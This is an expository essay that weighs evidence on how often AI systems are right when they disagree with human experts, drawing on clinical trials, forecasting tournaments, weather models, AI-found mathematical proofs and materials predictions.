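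Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases twice, once with an AI's prediction and once without. The rounds were four weeks apart, in random order. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. Because every pathologist also diagnosed every case unaided, the trial shows what they would have concluded on their own.

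The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them and was correct in 26. Guo and colleagues describe this as adopting the AI's error 77.5% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show blind deference, because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12 were changes from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one.

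The 12 readings still matter, because the pathologists had been right on their own in at most 39 of the 120. They therefore gave up at least 31% of their correct diagnoses for the AI's wrong ones. But eight people read each case, so the 120 readings probably come from only 15 cases, and a different 15 might have given a very different percentage.

The pathologists more often made the opposite mistake, giving a wrong diagnosis about 340 times with the AI's correct prediction on screen. The AI's prediction was right in 97.7% of readings, six percentage points more often than the pathologists who could see it. In cases where either the AI or the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was right, but not both, the AI was right at least 95% of the time.

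This is the highest figure for an AI in any of these medical disputes, and it probably overstates how the system would do elsewhere. The trial took place at one hospital, which had also supplied slides for training the AI. Pathologists had been uncertain about the 99 cases from operations, which lowers the human score. The reference for those cases was the final diagnosis from tissue preserved after surgery, which is a better standard than another look at the same slide but still a pathologist's judgement. The system's AUC on a different task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, fell from 0.975 in earlier tests to 0.849 in consecutive new patients.

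### Language models against physicians

Language models have outscored physicians by large margins on written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a physician or AI system started with a short description and could ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis. A Microsoft system built on OpenAI's o3 model was right in about 80% of cases, while practising physicians averaged 20%. A language model graded each answer against the published diagnosis, which was treated as correct.

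The comparison measured overall accuracy, not accuracy on disputed cases, but a gap this large sets a minimum for how often the AI was right when the two disagreed. If an AI is right on 80% of cases and a physician on 20% of the same cases, the AI must be right in at least three quarters of the cases where their answers differ, however much their errors overlap.

However, the limit applies only to cases like these. The journal chooses unusual cases that somebody eventually solved, and the physicians had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines. The limit doesn't mean that a language model would be right in three out of four disputes with a doctor who can consult a specialist.

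The choice of judge matters more when assessing whether an answer was suitably cautious than when checking whether two diagnoses match, which is fairly simple. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four language models on health questions after deleting half of the user's last message. A good answer would acknowledge the gap or ask for more information. On a sample of 50 answers, language models acting as judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The model judges also tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked most cautious.

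This test was small, some of the shortened questions were still answerable, and it didn't compare diagnoses. Even so, a study that uses a language model to grade both physicians and AI should compare a sample of the model's grades with those of clinicians who don't know which answers came from the AI.

### The missing count

In breast screening, most cases that only the AI flagged were false alarms, though some were cancers that trained readers had missed. In the pathology trial, the AI was nearly always right when it disagreed with a pathologist. These results are compatible because cancer is rare among people being screened but common among patients whose tissue is sent to a pathologist. Neither result shows how often an AI would be right when it disagrees with experts in another setting.

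For most clinical disputes, we still lack counts from studies in which the AI and the doctor judge each case independently and every disagreement gets equally thorough follow-up, regardless of whose judgment prevails. The London records come close, because the AI and the first reader judged the mammograms separately and the follow-up covered every woman for 39 months. But the figures before arbitration combine the AI's flags with the first reader's. Separate counts of the women flagged only by the AI and those flagged only by the reader would show how often each was right.

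Even that count wouldn't show whether following the AI helps patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to study this for lung clots, using the fact that patients are matched with radiologists partly by chance. Suppose 1,000 patients with AI alarms go to radiologists who accept nearly all of them, and another 1,000 go to radiologists who reject half. If all 500 rejected alarms were real clots, and treatment cut the risk of death from 30% to 10%, the second group would have about 100 more deaths. If only one in ten were real, the second group would have about 10 more deaths, minus any deaths in the first group from bleeding caused by unnecessary blood thinners.

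The two sets of radiologists would also have to be alike in other ways that affect patients. The smaller difference would be hard to detect. If about 10% of patients died anyway, a study would need roughly 15,000 patients in each group to reliably detect 10 extra deaths per 1,000. The AI in this hospital system raised about 5,700 alarms in the scans studied.

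## Forecasting: disputes that events settle

Forecasting gives the clearest record of who is right when an AI and human experts disagree. Both sides state probabilities in advance, and no panel of specialists is needed to decide whether the event happened. In medicine, the treatment doctors choose can change the outcome and hide who was right, but a forecast about an election or a storm usually doesn't affect the result.

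### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

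Suppose an AI says there is an 80% chance that a bill will pass this year, and the experts say 30%.

| Outcome | AI's score (80%) | Experts' score (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| The bill fails | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The result on one bill proves little, because even if 80% was the right probability, the experts would still get the better score one time in five. But on 20 unrelated questions with the same two forecasts, the AI's forecasts imply that about 16 events will happen, and the experts' imply about 6. If either side's probability is correct, the other has less than a 1% chance of finishing with the better score. Smaller disagreements take many more questions to settle. If the forecasts were 52% and 48%, it would take about 3,400 questions to be that sure.

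### AI against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with them. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better).

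By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). These results don't prove that there is no difference, and the institute says only that parity is likely.

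The human forecasts in this comparison are old and come from a small group. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *The Copier Line* that they came from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. Of their questions with known outcomes, 521 came from data series such as share prices and 57 from prediction platforms. On those 57, the superforecasters beat the market's Brier score by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on other questions, but the margin of error on each figure is more than three times the difference between them.

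Today's AI systems and the 2024 superforecasters answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. It can therefore suggest that the two are about equally accurate, but it can't show who is right when they disagree about the same event. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but its objections are fair. The institute has promised a new human round for autumn 2026.

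Another problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price on questions from prediction platforms. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. By Dominus's estimate, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than someone who simply copied the price. A system that copies can look accurate while almost never disagreeing with anyone. (Dominus's headline claim, that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price they saw, is too harsh, because the scoring used a price ten days newer.)

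In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a fairer test. Ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and a team of top AI bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus compares the logarithms of the probabilities that each side gave to what happened, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 over 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less.

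The Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, or about 63 of 99. McNemar's statistic for a split of 63 to 36 is 7.4, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The average scores were nearly even because many of the bots' wins were bigger. The Pros were the better choice for a single question, but someone who relied on the bots for every question would have scored almost as well as someone who relied on the Pros.

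In September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* says recent tournament results are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests, though its writer works with one of the AI companies that competes. The comparison with the Pros is better evidence, because Metaculus used some of its best human forecasters and picked the bots by their results on other questions. It suggests the best bots are now close to the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months.

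### When the forecasts are far apart

These results cover all questions, including many where the AI and the humans said nearly the same thing. Nobody seems to have published a count limited to questions where AI and expert human forecasters gave very different forecasts. Metaculus highlights individual examples, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists expert and AI probabilities side by side but has expert medians for only six events.

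The closest substitute is to compare AI forecasts with market prices, which reflect the views of many traders. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 markets on the exchange Kalshi at five points in each market's life, without showing them the price. They looked at cases where Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points.

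| Market price | Claude's forecasts more than 20 points away | Outcome favoured Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 68 | 81% |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 52 | 65% |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 20% |

Claude was usually right when the market's odds were near even and usually wrong when they strongly favored one outcome. But the 68 forecasts in the first row may come from as few as 14 markets, because each market could appear up to five times. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

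The market prices in the last row may have been too extreme. A price below 10% or above 90% implies that the unlikely outcome has less than a 10% chance, but in these disputes it happened 20% of the time. Claude's forecasts were still worse because they overestimated that outcome's probability by an even larger margin. A trader who saw such a dispute should probably have adjusted their estimate slightly from the market price toward Claude's forecast.

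The same pattern holds for larger disagreements. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) groups bets in which a model's forecast was at least 50 points from the market price. The model's side came true in only 3% to 34% of these bets, depending on the model and the size of the gap. Simulated bets by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the more accurate models, still made money at these extremes, because a contract that costs 4 cents is profitable on average if it pays $1 one time in ten. There were very few such bets, so a handful of wins could account for the profit.

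Most of the models in that study were less accurate than the market, but some newer ones were slightly better. Claude Fable 5 beat the market's Brier score by 0.004 over 1,140 events, and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.003 over 866. An AI can therefore have a better record than the market overall and still be a poor guide when it flatly contradicts a market price that strongly favors one outcome.

Sometimes people can check the AI's reason before the event. In March 2026 the US government announced that it would release oil from its emergency reserve, and traders saw only about a 12% chance that the reserve's level for 1 April would be above 415 million barrels. An AI agent run by Gu and colleagues noticed that the official report gives the level at 7 a.m. on Fridays, and that the first contracts for the release had been awarded only on the Friday of the latest count. It bet correctly that the report would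 still show the old level. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a success, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent was right. A trader could have checked the counting rule in a few minutes, and that would have been more useful than knowing the agent's track record.

### Weather

Weather forecasting has far more data than political or economic forecasting, because forecasters make new predictions every day and instruments worldwide record the outcomes. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI models learn how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another from decades of weather records.

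In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model had beaten the leading European physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and forecast length. A year later its GenCast model, which produces a range of possible forecasts, beat the European equivalent on 97% of 1,320 combinations. The results aren't independent, since a model that gets Tuesday's pressure right will probably get Tuesday's wind right too, but they cover so many days that luck is a poor explanation. The AI models learned from a historical record built with a physics-based model, which filled the gaps between observations, so their success doesn't discredit the physics.

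Hurricane forecasts are harder to judge because there are so few hurricanes. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's cyclone model. In an early tally of that Atlantic season by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, the AI's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. The AI was also more accurate than the center's official forecasts. But the season had only 13 named storms, and many storms don't last long enough to test a five-day forecast.

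In October 2025, the American weather model repeatedly forecast that Hurricane Melissa would turn north earlier than it did, while the AI model forecast a track toward Jamaica. A few days before landfall, about 40 of the AI model's 50 simulations showed Melissa reaching Category 5, the top of the scale. The official forecaster mentioned this possibility but forecast a somewhat weaker storm because the track was still uncertain. Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane.

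If we read 40 simulations out of 50 as an 80% forecast, the AI's Brier score was 0.04. The official forecast gave a single wind speed rather than a probability of Category 5, so we can't score it the same way. The forecaster was reasonable to be cautious, since an 80% forecast should be wrong one time in five, and people remember Melissa partly because the AI was right.

### Averaging instead of choosing a side

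Someone who can't tell whether the AI or the experts are right can average their forecasts. In the bill example, the average of 80% and 30% is 55%, which scores 0.2025 if the bill passes and 0.3025 if it fails. Either way, that is 0.0625 better than the average of the two sides' scores.

This always happens when the sides differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes the general result, that the squared error of an average equals the members' average error minus a term for how much they differ. If A and H are the Brier scores of the AI and the humans, and D is the average squared gap between their forecasts, then

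score of the average = (A + H)/2 − D/4.

So averaging beats choosing a side by tossing a coin. The average beats the better side only if the two sides' scores differ by less than D/2. For forecasts of 80% and 30%, D is 0.25, so the average scores best unless one side's score on such questions is better than the other's by more than 0.125. This means 55% is the best of the three forecasts if between 42.5% and 67.5% of such events happen. Outside that range, the side whose forecast is closer to the actual percentage scores better than the average.

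*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that blending an AI's forecasts with market prices improved accuracy on one set of questions but not on another. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the AI, but a blend that gave the AI about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI scored 0.075, the market 0.097, and a blend 0.079 (lower is better), so adding the price didn't help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) similarly found that combining the best human with the best AI gave worse forecasts about new ventures than the AI alone.

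The weaker side can be useful without being nearly as good as the stronger one, as long as it makes different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already knows. This is a reason to combine an AI with humans rather than with more AIs. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average of many language models still had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better).

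An average can also be too cautious. Suppose a question starts at 50%, and the AI and the experts each find separate evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. The average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should forecast about 84%, because the two odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9. When the two sides disagree about a fact that somebody can look up, such as the date on which the government counts its oil, looking it up is better than averaging.

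### Where the record runs out

Many impressive results come from backtests, in which researchers ask an AI about events that have already happened. The AI may have seen the outcome in its training data, or may find it through a search meant to return only older pages. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The system's advantage appeared only after a statistical correction that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts, and an informal check on other questions didn't reproduce it. Live forecasts avoid the risk of leaked outcomes, so the 99 questions that Metaculus asked in advance are better evidence than a larger backtest.

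Even a set of live questions can cover fewer independent events than it seems to. Ten questions about inflation, interest rates and share prices may all depend on one war. Good Judgment's best example of humans beating an AI is the Federal Reserve's interest rate cut in September 2025. Superforecasters gave the cut a 100% chance, the market-implied probability was in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast was for a time below 90%. All three forecasts had the cut as the likely outcome. At 88%, the AI's Brier penalty would have been only 0.014, and one more correct call is little evidence of whether 100% was justified.

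Events hardly ever settle disputes about rare catastrophes. If experts put the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1% and an AI puts it at 1%, a century without the disaster is only about 2.5 times as likely if the experts are right as if the AI is. An AI may also have too few past cases to learn from. Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all the stronger hurricanes from an AI weather model's training data, and the model could not properly forecast Category 5 storms. Experts who understand the physics are more credible about such cases, even if the AI has the better record on ordinary days.

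Neither side has much of a record on questions about the distant future. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the AI company Mantic who thinks humans still have an edge over periods of years, although nobody has been able to test this rigorously. Policy disputes are usually about what would happen if a government did something. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. So even if an AI predicts elections as well as a superforecaster, there is not yet reason to trust it as much on what the winner's policies would do.

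## Mathematics and science: disputes settled by proof, records or experiment

If an AI supplies a proof, mathematicians can settle a dispute with it by checking the proof line by line, without waiting for an event. Anyone who finds no gap has to accept the conclusion, whatever they think of its source. Checking a claim about published records takes some searching, and testing a claim about molecules or materials can take months in a laboratory. Until the check is done, everyone has to rely on the AI's track record.

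### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid gives more pairs if you pick a longer distance and then shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1. For example, in a large grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking this grid by a factor of five gives about 6n pairs. Starting with the distance √65 instead gives each point away from the edge 16 such neighbours, or about 8n pairs.

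By choosing distances that occur in more and more ways as the grid grows, Erdős reached at least

n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs,

where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better. In particular, no fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, should be possible for arbitrarily large n. The best upper limit anyone has proved is roughly n^(4/3), from 1984.

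Mathematicians had several reasons to believe Erdős. Nobody had improved on the grid in nearly 80 years. In 2025 three mathematicians proved that most other ways of measuring distance in the plane obey a matching limit. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison gives this result as part of the reason for the belief. The conjecture also implied a related one about distinct distances, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had since essentially proved. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers found this last argument so persuasive that it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample.

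These reasons were weaker than they seemed. A true consequence is only modest evidence for the claim that implies it. Thomas Bloom, who runs an online database of Erdős's problems, also points out that most people who worked on the conjecture were probably trying to prove it. If few people look for a counterexample, 80 years without one is weak evidence that none exists.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found one. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which works roughly like this:

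1. Take a lattice (a regular grid) in a space with f complex coordinates, chosen so that it contains a great many vectors whose coordinates all have absolute value exactly 1.
2. Keep only the lattice points that lie within a window of fixed size.
3. Project those points onto one complex coordinate, which is an ordinary plane. Any two points that differ by one of the special vectors land exactly 1 apart.
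4. Repeat with larger and larger f.

Suppose the window holds at most B^f points, and the points have on average at least k^f neighbours at distance 1, where B and k are constants and k is greater than 1. Then the average number of neighbours is at least n^(log k/log B), a fixed power of n. If B were 1,000 and k were 2, the number of pairs would grow like n^1.1.

The hard part is finding suitable lattices for ever larger f without letting B grow or k shrink. The model took them from number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Algebraic number theorists already knew how to build infinite towers of such fields, but hardly anyone had thought these towers could help with a question about points in a plane.

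Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the simplified proof, explains why the idea was easy to miss. Erdős's grid uses one number field and an ever larger window. The natural generalisation uses a different field, still with an ever larger window, but every field gives the same rate as Erdős's, so there is no hint that changing the field would help. The model instead kept the window fixed and let the fields grow. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly tried to build a counterexample and had thought of letting the fields grow, but he considered it a frightening approach that often fails.

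### How the experts came to accept it

Two people at OpenAI, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, checked the proof first. They then asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, and he writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. The nine mathematicians then wrote their own shorter version, only a few pages long. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks this helped, because people might have been less willing to check a longer argument.

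A computer can now check the proof too. *Erdos90*, by plby, contains a version of the model's original argument in Lean, a programming language in which software accepts a proof only if every step follows.

The experts changed their minds about the conjecture because they could check this argument, and they would have had to change them even if the model had been wrong about everything else. An announcement is much weaker evidence than an argument experts can check, as Gowers's experience shows. He first heard the news on a video call, misunderstood it, and spent an evening coming to terms with the idea that an AI had proved the conjecture. He learned the next morning that the AI had disproved it.

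The AI's claim may also have been useful before anyone checked it. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But they had no particular reason to look. Her guess is hard to test, since she made it after seeing the answer, but it suggests that an AI that disagrees with experts can help them just by making them take a neglected possibility seriously.

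OpenAI's proof showed that some fixed exponent above 1 is possible, without giving its value. The simplified proof gives 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and reached 1.014. Even at that rate, n has to grow by a factor of about 10⁷¹ for the average number of neighbours to rise tenfold, so the effect will never be visible in a drawing. But the conjecture was about n growing without limit, so any fixed exponent above 1 refutes it. The true rate is still unknown and could be anywhere from n^1.014 to n^1.333. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) describes a computer search for parameters that would raise Sawin's figure.

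### The attempts that failed

Wood warns that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI found the counterexample while testing its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and its announcement gives no count of the failures.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, did publish their failures. In December 2025 they gave Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, all 700 problems that Bloom's database then listed as open. Aletheia checks its own work, and it put forward 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians were able to reach a verdict on 200:

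| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but somebody had already published a solution | 8 | 4% |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that had passed the AI's own check were wrong, and only one in 40 was new. Feng and colleagues think none of the five new solutions would merit a research paper. Newer systems may well do better, but few companies have published figures this complete.

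*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that dividing 13 by 700 doesn't give a success rate, because the 13 include existing solutions that the AI only located, and some of the 700 problems weren't really open. For a mathematician who has just received an AI's answer, the 200 graded answers are a better guide than the 700 problems.

Finding the mathematical errors was easier and quicker than establishing what Erdős had meant and whether somebody had already solved the problem. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five during this search. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives the totals as four new and nine old, so the number of new ones may have fallen again since. Problem 397, one of those with an old solution, turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese test for choosing an olympiad team.

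Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, mistakenly thought an AI had been the first to solve Problem 333. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted the AI's proof to Bloom's website and claimed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. Neither a person nor Lean could have found this error by checking the proof's logic, because the false claim was about who solved the problem first.

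In May 2026 a separate DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that figure applies to every problem attempted, each solution cost roughly $10,000. The team used only problems that people had already written in formal logic, so software could check the answers.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists further conjectures that researchers claim to have settled with AI's help, including a 1979 conjecture by Bernhart and Kainen that five language models helped disprove. The paper presents the list as a record of claims, not a count of solved problems.

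### What a check costs

Mathematicians can tolerate these failure rates, which would be alarming in a hospital. If a specialist needs four hours to check an answer, and 13 answers in 200 are worth having, as in the DeepMind study, she will spend about 60 hours checking for each worthwhile answer she finds. She doesn't have to decide whether the AI is trustworthy, because she will soon know whether each answer is right.

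If each check took a year of laboratory work instead, she would need about 15 years to find one good answer. Before starting a check, she would want strong grounds for believing the claim, which would have to come from the AI's record or her own knowledge of the subject. If a share p of an AI's claims is good and each check takes time t, finding a good claim takes t/p on average. An unreliable AI can therefore be very useful when checks are quick, but nearly useless when they are slow.

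Formal proof can make c much smaller once somebody has translated the argument into a formal language such as Lean. Translation used to be slow work for specialists. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that translated the seven main theorems of two research papers on Erdős's problems. One of the papers took 8,513 lines of Lean. A commercial tool, Aristotle, had failed on both papers after tens of hours.

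### Proofs that nobody can read

The unit distance proof was short enough for people to read. Later in 2026, AI companies announced much larger results, and experts had to decide what to believe without following the whole argument.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims that they do. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest in motion, which two of the four official versions of the problem allow. A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 working at once, found the proof in about 88 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. OpenAI says it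 does not intend to claim the prize.

Scientific American reported that day that a Millennium problem had been solved for only the second time. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution and the mismatch is probably not fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

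The claim is therefore probably right, but the evidence for it is the Lean code and Hansen's reading of it. A formal proof of something else doesn't support the written paper, so mathematicians still have to check the paper's argument separately.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Their paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* described the paper. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

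Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. Its Lean version runs to about 17 million lines, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the argument. But specialists certified it within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the top of the file matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and other programs then rechecked the proof. Mathematicians widely expected the hypothesis to be true, so the AI wasn't contradicting them, but the same method would work for a result that did.

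With Lean, people need to trust the checking software and those who compare the formal statement with the real problem, rather than the AI system. That comparison is usually short enough for people to make. For example, OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Five outside physicists checked that the formal statement matched the problem and said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

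One of OpenAI's October announcements did contradict a long-held assumption in computer science, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI announced a disproof and released the model's output so that experts could examine it. The announcement alone isn't enough reason for an outsider to treat the hypothesis as refuted. Such claims can be right, as the unit distance result was, but Aletheia's 137 flawed answers show how often a plausible proof is wrong.

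### Errors in papers and answer keys

An AI can also contradict the written record, and people can often check its claim by looking something up. In five of Aletheia's 13 good results, Bloom's database listed a problem as open, the AI named a paper that had solved it, and a mathematician could check the claim by reading the paper. OpenAI had reported ten similar finds by GPT-5 in October 2025.

In 2025 Bianchi and colleagues had a GPT-5-based checker look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in published AI research papers. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor. When such a checker flags a miscalculation in a paper, a reader should therefore expect the checker to be right, even though the paper's authors and reviewers missed the mistake. The reader can usually confirm the mistake by redoing the calculation.

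Son and colleagues got a far worse result the same year from 83 papers with known errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found only 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its flags were correct. The model was older and the errors were harder, but the scoring also differed. Bianchi and colleagues asked experts to judge each flag, whereas Son and colleagues counted a flag as correct only if it matched an error already on their list. Correct flags for unlisted errors therefore counted as mistakes, as in the first phase of the test on medical reviews, so 6% is a lower limit on how often o3's flags were right.

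Expert-written answer keys for AI tests also contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published evidence. The exam's makers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. In June 2026 Epoch AI revised its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, to address errors in 42% of the problems.

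When an AI disagrees with such a key, its answer is worth checking. But these error rates don't give the chance that the AI is right, because both answers can be wrong. The person who wrote a mathematics problem can often settle the matter in an hour by working through the AI's solution. A biology question may depend on which of two published experiments was right, and somebody may have to repeat one of them to find out.

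### Claims that need a laboratory

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes minutes to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, usually because researchers have to grow crystals of the protein and measure how they scatter X-rays.

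Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data from 102 crystals. The typical prediction differed from the experimental structure by about 1.0 ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre. Experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms differed from each other by about 0.6 ångström, so some of AlphaFold's apparent error may come from the crystals. But some parts of the predictions that AlphaFold rated with very high confidence were badly wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

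That is sensible advice for a chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket in a protein, where an error of two ångströms can ruin the design. She can use the prediction to decide which molecules to try first, then test whether they bind. The check is much quicker if somebody already has the data. Andrei Lupas's group in Germany had failed for a decade to work out one protein's structure from its X-ray measurements. With AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, they did it in half an hour.

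It is harder to check whether a predicted material is new. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which should be stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them. That is good evidence that the system can recognise stable crystals, but 736 is a tiny fraction of the total, and chemists probably chose the ones that were easiest or most interesting to make. The materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful.

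A robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, tried to make 58 predicted materials in 2023 and reported success with 41. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They estimated that two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random. The predictions had assumed that each kind of atom keeps to its own positions, and the two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns. People therefore still needed expert judgement to identify what the robots had made.

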